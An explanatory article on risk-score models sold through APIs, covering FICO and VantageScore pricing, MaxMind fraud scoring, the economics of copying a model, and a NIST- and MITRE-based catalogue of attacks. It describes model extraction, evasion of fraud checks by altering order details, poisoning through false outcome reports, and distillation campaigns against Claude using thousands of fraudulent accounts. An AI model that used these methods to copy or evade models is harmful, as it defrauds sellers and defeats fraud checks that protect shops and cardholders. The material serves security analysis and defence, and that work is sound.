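# Predictive models sold through APIs: commerce, security and exploitation by third parties

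## What is a model sold through an API, and who is involved?

A risk score is a number that estimates the chance of an unwanted event, or ranks people, businesses or transactions by that chance. The event may be an unpaid loan, a fraudulent card payment, an illness or an insurance claim. Many firms that rely on risk scores buy them one at a time from a company that has built a statistical model to compute them. They buy them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send a request to another and get an answer. The company that runs the model and charges for its answers is the seller. The firm that sends requests and acts on the answers is the client. The scored person is the person or business the score is about, who is usually not the seller's customer and may never have heard of the seller.

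Buying a model makes more economic sense than building one. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), a scoring system is expensive to develop but very cheap to run, so scoring a few million cases costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred. A single model can therefore serve many clients.

### How a model turns facts into a score

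*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) defines a predictive model as a function that takes a list of features and returns either a category (such as "fraud" or "not fraud") or a number. Features are recorded facts, such as the size of an order or the age of an account.

Training means finding that function. The builder collects past cases whose outcome is known, and an algorithm chooses the weights that best connect the features to the outcomes. For a credit score, according to the Federal Reserve Board, the builder takes a sample of credit records from one date and looks at who fell behind on payments over the next 18 to 24 months. By a traditional rule of thumb, the sample should include at least 1,500 bad accounts. The builder divides each continuous feature, such as the share of a credit limit in use, into ranges (say, under 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent,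 and over 90 percent) and gives each range a number of points. A person's score is the sum of the points. A typical model uses only eight to fifteen features. The builder checks the model on cases held back from training, then puts the result on a convenient scale.

Once a model is trained, someone can query it by supplying the features of a new case, and they get a number back. The query doesn't change the model's weights, although the seller may keep it and train on it later.

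A small invented fraud model starts at −5. It adds 2.5 if the buyer's internet connection runs through an anonymising network and 1.5 if the goods are going to a different country from the card's billing address, and it subtracts 1 if the buyer's account is more than a year old. The total, z, is the logarithm of the odds of fraud, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. This is logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring. An order with none of the three features has z = −5, a 0.7 percent chance of fraud. If a new customer orders through an anonymising network and wants the goods sent abroad, z is −1 and the chance is 27 percent.

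A client can use this model without learning the −5 or the 2.5. Tramèr and colleagues call a model "black-box" if outsiders can only query it, and "white-box" if they can download it. Sellers of risk scores generally keep their models black-box.

### One fraud check from start to finish

Suppose an online camera shop buys fraud scores from the seller of that small model. The customer order below is invented, but the steps follow the documentation of minFraud, a fraud-scoring service run by the company MaxMind.

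A new customer orders a $900 lens for delivery abroad. Before the shop ships it, the shop's server sends a request to the model's seller. The request includes the shop's credentials, which in MaxMind's *minFraud API Requests* are an account number and a licence key, used as a username and password. It also includes details of the order: the customer's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), email address, billing and delivery addresses, the digits that identify the card's issuing bank, the contents of the basket and the price. The shop decides how many of these details to send. MaxMind's *Evaluate a Transaction* lists no mandatory fields, but notes that more information makes the score more accurate.

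The score comes back while the customer is still at the checkout. According to MaxMind's *minFraud API Responses*, it ranges from 0.01 to 99, and a score of 20 means a 20 percent chance of fraud. The camera shop gets a 27. The response may also include reason codes, a short list of the factors that moved the score. MaxMind gives each one a multiplier that shows how much it raised or lowered the score. In the invented case, the anonymous connection raised the score from 0.7 to 7.6, a multiplier of about 11, and the foreign delivery address raised it from 7.6 to 27, a multiplier of about 3.5.

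The score affects an order only when the shop applies a cut-off, the score at which its decision changes. MaxMind's *Set thresholds for risk scores* gives the example of accepting orders that score 5 or below, rejecting those at 50 or above, and having a person review the rest. Across all minFraud users, about 9 percent of scores are 5 or higher and 3 percent are 50 or higher, so a shop with average traffic and these cut-offs would reject about 3 percent of its orders and review another 6 percent. MaxMind tells clients to set their own cut-offs by weighing the cost of fraud against the cost of manual review and of turning good customers away, so two shops can properly make different decisions about orders that both score 27.

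At the camera shop, a score of 27 leads to a manual check. An employee phones the customer, hears a plausible story and ships the lens. Six weeks later the real cardholder disputes the payment, and the bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback). The shop reports the chargeback to the model's seller. MaxMind's *Report transactions* lists four labels for these reports: chargeback, suspected fraud, spam or abuse, and not fraud. MaxMind uses the reports to build custom models for the client and to adjust later scores for orders that share an IP address, email, device, phone number or delivery address with the reported one. MaxMind's own estimate is that reporting increases the amount of fraud detected by 10 to 50 percent.

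The seller therefore learns how its predictions turned out mainly from what clients choose to tell it, often weeks later. If the shop had refused the order, no chargeback could have followed, and neither the shop nor the seller would have found out whether the refusal was right.

### Who sees what

Many clients don't write the code that sends these requests. An integration partner, a software firm that connects clients to the seller's API, writes it for them. One such partner is Foxy, which runs checkout pages for online shops. In Foxy's *Set up minFraud fraud screening*, the merchant mainly has to choose a score threshold, and any order that scores above it fails automatically. A threshold of 0 turns the service off, while 100 records scores without blocking anyone.

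Partners often hold the customer's credentials too. Billtrust, which sells invoicing and credit software to businesses, asks for the customer's Experian client ID, client secret, subscriber code, username and password to set up credit reports. The seller may see only one partner account for hundreds of shops. MaxMind therefore requires resellers, payment providers and gateways to send an identifier for the shop each order came from.

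Credit scoring adds another participant, the data bureau, which collects records about people from lenders, courts and debt collectors. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the three dominant bureaus in the United States. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board reported that they received data from more than 30,000 sources and held files on roughly 225 million people.

| Participant | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
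|---|---|---|
| Seller | The model, and the requests and answers of all its clients | How a case turned out, unless someone reports it |
| Client | Its own requests, scores and reason codes, and what happened next | The model's weights, and other clients' requests |
| Integration partner | Requests and answers that pass through its software, and often the client's credentials | The model's weights |
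| Data bureau | The scored person's file, and who has asked about it | The client's cut-off |
| Scored person | The client's decision | The cut-off, and in fraud checks usually the score itself |

How much a scored person can find out depends heavily on the kind of score. Americans can buy their own credit scores and get a free copy of their file from each credit bureau once a year. A customer whose lens order fails a fraud check may see only an error message, which the shop writes if it uses Foxy's platform.

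### Submitted-data scores and file-based scores

minFraud is a submitted-data score: the seller computes it from facts that the client sends. The fraud score from Sift, another company in the same market, works in a similar way. The client sends a stream of events, such as a new account or a purchase, and can ask for a score with each one. Sift's *Secure your business from login to chargeback* gives the example of a rule that acts automatically when the country is Canada and the score is above 80. The client then sends its decisions back to Sift.

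A file-based score comes from records that the seller or a data bureau already holds, so the client sends little more than an identity. The best-known example is the FICO Score, a number from 300 to 850 that most US lenders use. FICO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes an unusual arrangement in which FICO writes the algorithm and the three bureaus apply it to their own files. The lender generally pays the bureau for each score, and the bureau pays FICO. FICO does not collect or store the credit records, except for de-personalised data used in product development. In the terms used above, the bureau is the seller and FICO is its supplier. The main rival, VantageScore, belongs to a joint venture of the same three bureaus.

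A request for a file-based score therefore contains little data. The sample request in FintechOS's *Experian*, a guide to one integration partner's connection to the bureau, has a name, a year of birth, a Social Security number, an address and a few codes for the scores wanted, but no balances or payment history. In Experian's *VantageScore 3.0 & 4.0 Guide*, the caller's only choice about the score is which of the two versions to use. Responses can still include explanations. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, described an Experian API that returned up to four "risk factors" with each score, among them "Too many consumer finance company accounts".

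The distinction matters for security because only a submitted-data score lets the client choose the inputs freely. The camera shop could resend its lens order with an ordinary home IP address, then a third time with a domestic delivery address, and see how much the score changed each time. It could also send invented orders. This freedom has honest uses, such as testing the connection before going live, and MaxMind asks clients to mark such orders as tests. It would also help someone copy the model or find a fraudulent order that it fails to detect.

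A lender with access to a file-based score can choose whose score to request, but little else. To learn how a lower card balance affects the score, it has to find someone with a lower balance, or wait for a borrower to pay one down and for the bank to report it. The bureaus also record who has asked about a file and keep that record for up to two years. Consumers can place a security freeze on their own file, which Krebs on Security found blocked the Experian lookup entirely.

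Some products combine data supplied by the client or consumer with data already on file. minFraud combines what the client sends with MaxMind's own history, including when MaxMind first saw an email address and whether an IP address has been linked to suspicious activity at other clients' sites. The same order can therefore score differently next month, and the client controls only part of the input. FICO's UltraFICO Score supplements the credit file with data from checking, savings or money market accounts that the consumer agrees to share. It is useful to classify any product by how much of the input the client can change at will.

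### From store credit to language models

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American retailers and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve Board. These lenders built models from their own data for their own use, sometimes with a consultant's help. They had no practical way to get the full credit history of someone who was not yet a customer.

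Scores became a product once the bureaus had national files and computers fast enough to search them. In 1987 Management Decision Systems introduced a bankruptcy score based entirely on bureau records, and TransUnion began to supply a score along with an online, real-time credit report. This was broadly the modern arrangement, in which a buyer submits a person's identity and receives a score. The FICO Score followed in 1989. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy much of the country's mortgage debt from lenders, recommended bureau scores for the loans they bought, which helped make the scores standard.

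In the 2010s, cloud services let people who owned neither a bureau nor a scoring company sell predictions. A user could upload a table of past cases, have the service train a model on it, and let others query the model. Google made its Prediction API available to everyone in May 2011. In *Google Prediction API helps all apps to adapt and learn*, its product manager, Travis Green, announced a gallery where users would be able to sell access to their models. The start-up BigML opened a marketplace in October 2012. BigML's *World's First Marketplace for Predictive Models* (2012) explained that owners could set one price for a model and another for its predictions. They could also publish a model as a black box, which others could query but not buy or clone. Amazon and Microsoft also ran prediction services. Of the services Tramèr and colleagues surveyed in 2016, only Google's and BigML's let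 model owners charge other users for queries. Almost all of the services returned precise confidence values with each prediction.

Both kinds of risk score are still sold, through a growing number of channels. In October 2025 FICO announced a programme that lets mortgage resellers, which combine reports from all three bureaus for lenders, calculate and distribute FICO Scores themselves. The largest newcomers are the sellers of large language models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their clients also send a key and an input and pay for the output, but the input is free text, and the output can run to many pages instead of a single number. The client writes nearly all of what the model receives. The best-documented cases of copying through an API involve these models.

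## How does a risk score earn money?

A scoring model is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its seller loses money until the model has answered many queries. Suppose the seller in the camera-shop example spends $2 million a year on data and staff, pays a tenth of a cent in computing for each answer, and charges 5 cents. It keeps 4.9 cents per answer, so it needs about 41 million queries a year to break even. It would lose about $1.5 million on 10 million queries and make $2.9 million on 100 million.

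The business therefore depends on clients who come back with every new order or applicant and cannot work out the scores themselves, because a client with its own copy of the model could stop paying. If the owner sells the model outright, as BigML's marketplace allowed, that buyer pays only once.

FICO's accounts show how profitable selling scores can be. The company took in $1,168.6 million from scores in the year to September 2025, according to *Segment Information*, a note in its annual filing. That was 59 percent of its revenue. In the following nine months, FICO took in another $1,238.4 million from scores and spent $121.2 million running that business, or about 10 cents per dollar of revenue. Its software business spent 72 cents per dollar. Score revenue was $381 million higher than in the same nine months a year earlier, while expenses rose by only $18 million.

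These margins overstate how profitable the trade is as a whole. They exclude share-based pay and head-office costs, and much of the growth came from higher prices. FICO also leaves the cost of collecting and storing credit records to the bureaus, so a seller that has to gather its own data would keep less of each dollar.

### Ways of charging

Sellers can charge for each query, collect a royalty from whoever delivers the score, sell a subscription, or take a fee when the client's transaction goes through. US mortgage scores are sold in most of these ways, at the prices below. Equifax's price comes from *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027* (Nunes, 2026). The prices for TransUnion and FICO come from *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026), and the subscription terms come from *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO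 for more time* (Sexton, 2026).

| Way of charging | What the client pays for | Price for a US mortgage score |
|---|---|---|
| Per query | Each score | VantageScore 4.0: $1 from Equifax through 2027, $0.99 from TransUnion through 2028. FICO Score: $10 in 2026 |
| Royalty | Each score, with the money passing through a bureau or reseller | FICO Score: $4.95 in 2026, for lenders that also pay the funded-loan fee |
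| Outcome fee | Each loan that goes ahead | FICO Score: $33 per funded loan in 2026, on top of the royalty |
| Subscription | Access for a period | FICO Score: an option for 2027, with no public price |

A per-query fee suits small clients because they pay only for what they use, but it gives every client a reason to query less. A shop paying 5 cents a check might skip orders under $20. A subscription removes that reason because extra queries are free. Unless the seller caps queries, a client can also send them just to study the model at no extra charge.

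A company paid through royalties can sell scores without holding any records, but it depends on the firms that hold them. The three bureaus supplied 60 percent of FICO's total revenue in the nine months to June 2026, up from 51 percent a year earlier. They also compete with FICO through VantageScore.

The outcome fee moves part of the cost from applications that don't lead to a loan to those that do. In 2026 a lender could pay FICO $10 per score, or $4.95 per score plus $33 for each loan it funded. If a lender buys one score per application and funds a share *f* of applications, the second option costs an average of 4.95 + 33*f* dollars per application, which equals $10 when *f* is about 15 percent. A lender that funds one application in ten would pay an average of $8.25 per application, and one that funds half would pay $21.45. The fee depends on whether the loan closes, not on whether the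 borrower repays it, so it doesn't directly reward FICO for an accurate prediction.

### FICO against VantageScore

A lender that wants to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac needs a credit score from a model that the two companies accept. This requirement allowed FICO to raise its price several times in recent years. FICO's score revenue for January to March 2026 was $475.0 million, 60 percent higher than a year earlier, and the company attributed the growth mainly to a higher price for mortgage scores and more mortgage lending. In July to September, Ehsan reports, revenue from new mortgages rose 72 percent although the number of scores fell by a high single-digit percentage. Those figures imply that FICO's average revenue per mortgage score rose by 85 to 90 percent in a year.

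The bureaus responded with a much cheaper product. Equifax and TransUnion can sell VantageScore 4.0 for about $1 partly because they own the model and sell the credit files it scores. Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, counted 2.2 million VantageScore mortgage lookups in April to June 2026, nearly three times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Nunes. Even if lenders paid $1 for each, the total would be about half a percent of the $400 million FICO earned from selling scores to businesses in the same three months.

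Price alone shifted few loans to VantageScore 4.0, which in September 2026 still accounted for only 5 percent of the mortgages that lenders packaged into securities. That month the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders. On September 28 it announced that the two companies would use a single table of fees for both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO scores. FICO's share price fell 27 percent the next day.

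The table sets an upfront fee on each loan that depends partly on the borrower's score. If a borrower has a FICO Score of 715 and a VantageScore of 740, a lender that submits the 740 under a shared table may get a lower fee and can then offer a cheaper loan. That advantage is worth far more to the lender than the $9 it saves on the score.

VantageScore's share of the mortgage securitization market passed 20 percent in October, according to the company's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The value of loans delivered with the model rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion, while overall mortgage volume fell by 29 percent. If the market had not shrunk, the same rise would have taken the share to about 14 percent. One month is also a short record, especially right after a rule change.

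FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, said in early November that the company had seen no significant loss of volume. Both statements can be true if lenders order both scores and submit the one that gives the better terms. Equifax's figures are consistent with this, since millions of VantageScore lookups took place in the spring, when the model had at most a small share of loans. If so, competition has so far left lenders paying $1 for a VantageScore in addition to $10 for a FICO score.

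Lansing also argues that VantageScore is priced too low for the risk it carries. Letting lenders pick the more favourable of two scores for each borrower would be a problem whichever model predicts better, because the same pricing table would bring in less money from the same loans. Unless defaults also fell, someone would have to cover the difference.

VantageScore estimates that full adoption of its model would save the mortgage market nearly $1 billion in the first year. Mortgages made up 58 percent of FICO's score revenue in July to September 2026. If that share held all year, FICO would earn a little under $1 billion a year from mortgage scores. The estimated savings are therefore about equal to everything lenders pay FICO for those scores. To save that much, lenders would have to stop buying FICO Scores almost entirely, or the estimate would have to include savings from elsewhere.

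In October 2026 FICO froze its wholesale price at $10 for lenders in its Preferred Program (Kingsley 2026, *FICO holds pat on wholesale score pricing as credit overhaul accelerates*). The price includes both the Classic FICO Score and the newer FICO Score 10T. By July, more than 70 mortgage lenders had signed up for the newer version (Finkelstein 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). In November FICO said it was moving to customer-by-customer pricing for mortgages, and it declined to give investors a revenue forecast for the coming year.

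Many lenders say they cannot tell what they will pay. On November 25, The Mortgage Collaborative, a network of independent lenders, asked FICO to postpone its 2027 pricing from January 1 to April 1, or until every bureau and credit provider could offer the subscription, whichever came later. Lenders buy scores through these providers, and many did not know whether theirs would offer it. The network also asked FICO to publish final terms, including how charges apply when a lender reissues a report or funds a loan.

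FICO replied that it had given all approved resellers several monthly pricing options, and that resellers decide which to use and what to charge for the whole credit package. It said several resellers had committed to be ready by January 1, and that early adopters already account for nearly 25 percent of mortgage volume. It also accused the network of repeating misunderstandings, and said "FICO's pricing does not include a funded-loan fee". Ehsan lists a $33 fee per funded loan for 2026, so FICO probably meant the 2027 prices that the letter was about.

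FICO's reply does not settle the complaint, because a lender that has to choose a plan by January still needs to know the final price, even though a reseller may well set it. Selling through intermediaries lets FICO reach thousands of lenders cheaply, but it also means no single company can give a lender the full terms.

### What clients give back

Clients give the seller data as well as money. Each chargeback that the camera shop reports also helps the seller score orders at other shops. MaxMind has an interest in encouraging these reports, so its estimate of how much they help calls for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. A new competitor could hire equally good statisticians and still lack years of labelled orders from thousands of shops.

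Credit scoring relies on the same exchange at a larger scale. Lenders send credit bureaus records of who has repaid, then buy scores computed from all lenders' records. Each lender shares a little private information about its own customers and gets much more about other lenders' customers in return.

Returned data also makes it harder to leave. If the camera shop moves to another fraud-score seller after two years, it loses any custom model trained on its chargebacks. It can give the new seller its own order records, but not the data other shops reported to the old one. It must also choose new cut-offs, because a 27 from the new model may correspond to a 10 percent chance of fraud or a 40 percent chance. The safest method is to run both services for a few months and wait for the chargebacks. At 20,000 orders a month and 5 cents a score, paying for a second service for three months adds only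 $3,000. Staff time and mistakes made while the shop adjusts its cut-offs are likely to cost more.

A mortgage lender that moves from FICO to VantageScore loses no history, because the credit bureaus hold the same files whichever model they apply. This helps explain how VantageScore's share could quadruple in a month once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treated the two scores alike.

Software and rules still slow lenders down. According to Sexton, The Mortgage Collaborative warned that even the new prices would require lenders to update and test loan-processing systems, pricing engines, sales platforms and fee disclosures. A new model takes longer, and the FHFA is aiming to fully introduce FICO Score 10T by September 2028, as Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*.

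### When copying pays

A client can also stop paying by building a copy of the seller's model, which is called model extraction. The client sends the model a set of inputs, records the scores, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. The surrogate is cheap to build because the client uses these scores in place of the outcome data that the seller had to collect.

Whether it is worth doing depends on four numbers. Let *p* be the price of a query, *q* the number of queries needed to make the copy, *c* the cost of building it, and *N* the number of lookups the client expects to need while the copy remains useful. Buying all the lookups costs *pN*. Copying costs *pq* for the queries plus *c* for the work, and the copy then answers for free. Copying is cheaper when

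*pN* > *pq* + *c*, or equivalently *N* > *q* + *c*/*p*.

In an invented case with a price of $0.05 per lookup, 1,500 queries and a building cost of $20,000, the threshold is 1,500 + 20,000/0.05, or 401,500 lookups. A shop with 2,000 orders a month would take almost 17 years to reach it, while a payment company with 2 million a month would take about six days.

The queries cost only $75 in this example. If a defence forced the client to send ten times as many, the threshold would rise by 13,500 lookups, or about 3 percent. Doubling the building cost would raise it by 400,000. Economically, a defence that makes the copy harder to build is therefore worth more than one that only makes the client buy more queries, unless the extra queries also delay the client or get it caught.

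A higher price also makes a score more tempting to copy. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold is about 4 million lookups at half a cent each and 41,500 at 50 cents. By the same rule, the highest price at which a client has no reason to copy is *c*/(*N* − *q*), or about 2 cents for a client that expects a million lookups. This is one reason for the seller to offer a discount to its largest clients, who gain the most from a copy.

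The simple rule usually overstates the benefit of copying because it assumes that the surrogate is as good as the original and costs nothing to run. Let *e* be the average extra cost per lookup of running the surrogate and of the mistakes it adds. The threshold becomes (*pq* + *c*)/(*p* − *e*), and if *e* is as large as *p*, copying never saves money. If queries cost 5 cents each, missing just one additional $900 fraud in every 18,000 orders wipes out the entire saving, because the loss averages 5 cents an order. If the copy misses one more in every 30,000 orders, the loss is 3 cents an order and the threshold rises to about 1 million lookups.

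A fraud model also goes out of date as criminals change their methods, and the copy receives no new reports from other clients. In the original example, a client with 50,000 orders a month would need eight months to recover its costs, so it loses money if the copy is useless after six. If the client risks a lawsuit or the loss of its account, *c* should also include the expected cost of these.

With a subscription, the queries used for copying may cost nothing extra, and the client saves money only when it cancels. Copying saves money overall if the subscription fees over the surrogate's useful life exceed the cost of building and running the surrogate, including the cost of its mistakes.

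These calculations apply to a client that copies the model to save on its own lookups. A competitor that sells the copy can spread the cost of building it over all its customers' lookups, so it may profit even when no single client would.

### Scores that need a file

The rule fails for file-based scores because the buyer pays for the use of data as well as a model. Suppose a card company buys scores for $1 each without seeing the credit files behind them, then somehow obtains an exact copy of the formula. To score the next applicant, it still needs that person's balances, payment history and account ages. If a bureau charges $5 for the full file, the company would spend $5 to avoid a $1 fee, so the copy would never save it money, however many applicants it scored.

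If the bureau charges *p* for a score and *r* for the records needed to compute it, someone using a copy of the model saves only *p* − *r* per score. The bureau sets both prices, so it can keep that difference small or negative. It can also refuse to supply records for use with a copy.

Mortgage lenders are a partial exception, because they normally buy the credit report along with the score, so they have the records to compute an imitation FICO Score and could save $10 each time. They still need FICO's score because the buyer of the loan has to accept it, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require a score from an approved model.

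The three credit bureaus were always best placed to do without FICO's formula, because they had the records and already had the lenders as customers. They built a competing model, but lenders used it for few of these loans until the regulator put it on the same terms as FICO's.

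## How does attacking a model differ from breaking into a computer system?

A client can copy a fraud model to save on fees without breaking into the seller's system. It uses its own key, sends requests in the proper format and pays for every answer. An intruder who takes the same model from the seller's server has to steal a password or exploit a software flaw. The seller loses exclusive control of its model in both cases, but an access check could stop only the intruder, because the client has permission to use the API.

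| | Breaking into a computer system | Attacking a model through its API |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller protects | Files, accounts and machines | The model's weights, the accuracy of its answers, the privacy of its training data, and income from queries |
| Who the attacker is | Usually an outsider, or an employee who exceeds their permissions | Often a paying client, or a scored person who supplies some of the inputs |
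| Which channel the attacker uses | A stolen password or a software flaw | Ordinary queries, the details of an order or application, or reports of outcomes |
| What counts as a breach | Someone reads, changes or blocks something without permission | Often unclear, because the seller permits each query and the harm lies in the total or the purpose |
| How the seller notices | Odd logins, security alerts, altered files | Patterns across many queries or accounts, or a rise in wrong scores weeks later |
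| How the seller repairs the damage | Corrects the code, replaces the key, restores a backup | Retrains the model, gives less detailed answers, closes accounts. It cannot recall a copy |

Attacking a model and breaking into a computer system can overlap. Someone who steals a client's API key has broken in, and can then copy the model by sending queries that look like the client's own.

### Harmless queries that add up

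Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) noted in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API. They tried to match each attack with a conventional one. For example, they compared fooling a model to "remote elevation of privilege", in which an attacker gains powers over a distant machine. For copying a model, they suggested unauthenticated tampering or the disclosure of valuable information, but ended the entry with a question mark. Their doubt was reasonable, since by their own description the copier queries the model legitimately.

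A seller that inspects queries one at a time will find nothing to refuse. Copying the model in the earlier pricing example took 1,500 queries, fewer than a shop with 2,000 orders a month normally sends. Anthropic distinguishes copying from normal use by the pattern of requests, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. One network it found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

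That network was part of a set of campaigns to copy Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude* puts the total at about 16 million queries from 24,000 accounts. That averages roughly 670 queries per account, which many honest customers would exceed. The accounts were fraudulent, so Anthropic could have stopped some of the copying with stricter checks at sign-up. A seller of fraud scores can receive the same mixture of traffic without any deception when many shops share an integration partner's account.

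### Why a seller cannot patch a model

Suppose a fraud-score API has a coding error that lets any client read another client's scores by changing a case number. A programmer can fix this by adding a check that the case belongs to the caller, and honest clients will notice no difference.

The camera shop's lens order scored 27. If the same fraudster uses an ordinary home connection instead of an anonymising network, the score falls to 2.9, and a shop that accepts every order scoring up to 5 ships the lens. The code contains no error, and the model has correctly learned that most orders from home connections are legitimate.

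The seller could increase the weight on foreign delivery from 1.5 to 2.1, which would raise this order's score to 5.2 and send it for review. Every new customer's order for a present delivered abroad would then go to review too, and the next fraudster could give a domestic address and score 0.7. The seller can improve the model with better features or more recent data, but each change also affects honest people's scores.

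More complicated models have the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts them with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Researchers adopted most defences because the defences seemed to work, and stronger attacks have since defeated many of them.

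### The ways to attack a queried model

Vassilev and colleagues give each kind of attack a code and sort those on predictive models mainly by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the non-profit research organisation MITRE now updates monthly, lists the techniques attackers use and gives each one a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work, "Demonstrated" means that someone has used it in a security exercise or a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels below come from the July 2026 release.

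| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST class | ATLAS technique | ATLAS label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trains a surrogate model on the answers | Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Realized |
| Evasion | Changes an input to get a wrong answer that suits them | Evasion (NISTAML.022), black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized |
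| Poisoning | Corrupts the data the model learns from | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized |
| Inferring data | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Feasible |
| Exhausting the service | Sends queries that slow or stop it for others | Energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014) | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Demonstrated |
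| Running up cost | Sends queries to increase someone else's bill | No separate class | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Feasible |
| Forbidden use | Uses correct answers for a purpose the seller prohibits | Misuse (NISTAML.04), for generative models only | No exact match. The nearest is External Harms (AML.T0048) | Realized |

NIST classifies copying a model as a "privacy compromise", even when the victim is a company. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" to cover the secrecy of the model as well as the privacy of the people in its training data.

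Most of these attacks require only the ability to send queries. Poisoning is the exception. It requires some control over the training data, so Vassilev and colleagues consider it hard to carry out in practice. A fraud-score client may already have that control through the outcomes it reports, and a dishonest one could report false outcomes, although the seller can check them against other clients' reports before using them.

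Exhausting a service is the attack least specific to models. MITRE's *Endpoint Denial of Service* (2020) describes the same attack on ordinary web applications, where repeated requests to a resource-intensive feature use up the server's capacity. A risk score takes very little computing, so an attacker would need far more queries to overload a service that sells risk scores than one that sells access to a language model.

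An attack that runs up costs hurts whoever pays for the queries. If a thief sends a million queries at 5 cents each with a client's stolen key, the client owes $50,000. The seller spends about $1,000 on computing, at the tenth of a cent per answer assumed earlier. Under a subscription with unlimited queries, the client would owe nothing extra and the seller would bear the $1,000.

Forbidden use fits the catalogues worst. NIST's misuse class covers people who get around technical restrictions on a generative model, for example to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions. An employer who borrows a shop's account to run fraud checks on job applicants bypasses no restriction in the model, and the scores may be accurate. But the employer has broken the contract, and possibly the law. Marshall and colleagues call authenticated but "inappropriate" access a grey area, and warn that a third party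 could build its own product on top of a model and use it to harm people. In such cases, they expect a company to disable the offender's account rather than open a security incident.

### What stays the same

Attacks on models add to the risks of conventional attacks rather than replacing them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) call conventional security models essential but incomplete where AI is involved, in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The NIST taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks, so a seller that worked only from its codes would miss threats such as stolen keys.

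OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the risks it considers most serious for APIs in its API Security Top 10. None of the ten risks in the 2023 edition requires a model behind the API, and all of them can affect a company that sells scores.

The first entry on the list is "broken object level authorization", the case-number error described above, in which the API checks that the caller has a valid key but not that the key gives access to the record requested. The second is broken authentication, which includes keys that are easy to guess or steal. Two more entries cover callers who can see or change fields they should not, or use functions meant for administrators. The list also includes insecure settings, old API versions that a company forgot to switch off, and servers that an attacker can trick into fetching an address the attacker chooses. Another entry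 is trusting data from other companies' APIs too much, which matters to a seller that buys in some of its features.

The remaining two entries are closer to attacks on models. "Unrestricted resource consumption" means that the API sets no effective limit on what callers can use, which exposes the company to high bills and makes copying easier. "Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows" covers automated use of a permitted function on a harmful scale, such as software that buys every ticket to a concert. OWASP notes that this can happen without any coding error. Valid requests can therefore harm other systems as well as models, although a ticket seller can at least see which tickets have been sold.

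A seller also needs conventional security controls to detect and stop an attack on its model. It needs logs that show who sent each query to notice that 500 accounts are sending parts of one systematic set, and it must be able to revoke their keys quickly to stop them. If several firms share one key, the seller can't tell which firm sent a query, and revoking the key cuts off honest users too.

Marshall and colleagues judged in 2019 that the software around a model was still easier to compromise than the model itself. That judgement is old, but attackers still use conventional methods. For example, MITRE labels the abuse of valid accounts, including stolen API keys, "Realized" (AML.T0012).

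Whether break-ins or attacks on the model matter more depends on the kind of score. Most of the risk for file-based scores depends on keys and access checks, because a stolen key can expose people's scores and sometimes their files. With a submitted-data score, a stolen key alone gives a thief no files, and copying or evading the model is a greater concern.

### Are attacks on models mostly academic?

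The evidence suggests that criminals use some of the attacks on models that researchers have devised. Other attacks seem to remain confined to research, while criminals continue to use conventional methods such as stealing passwords.

Evasion attacks happen in practice. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of others, to claim unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. US prosecutors say that, in a later case, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

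Real attackers seem to use simpler methods than those in much of the research on evasion, which uses mathematical optimisation to find the smallest change that fools a model. MITRE labels those techniques only "Demonstrated", while it labels changing an input by hand "Realized". Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100, or about 2 percent, that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. The share among all phishing pages could be higher or lower, because the samples did not include pages that fooled the detector completely.

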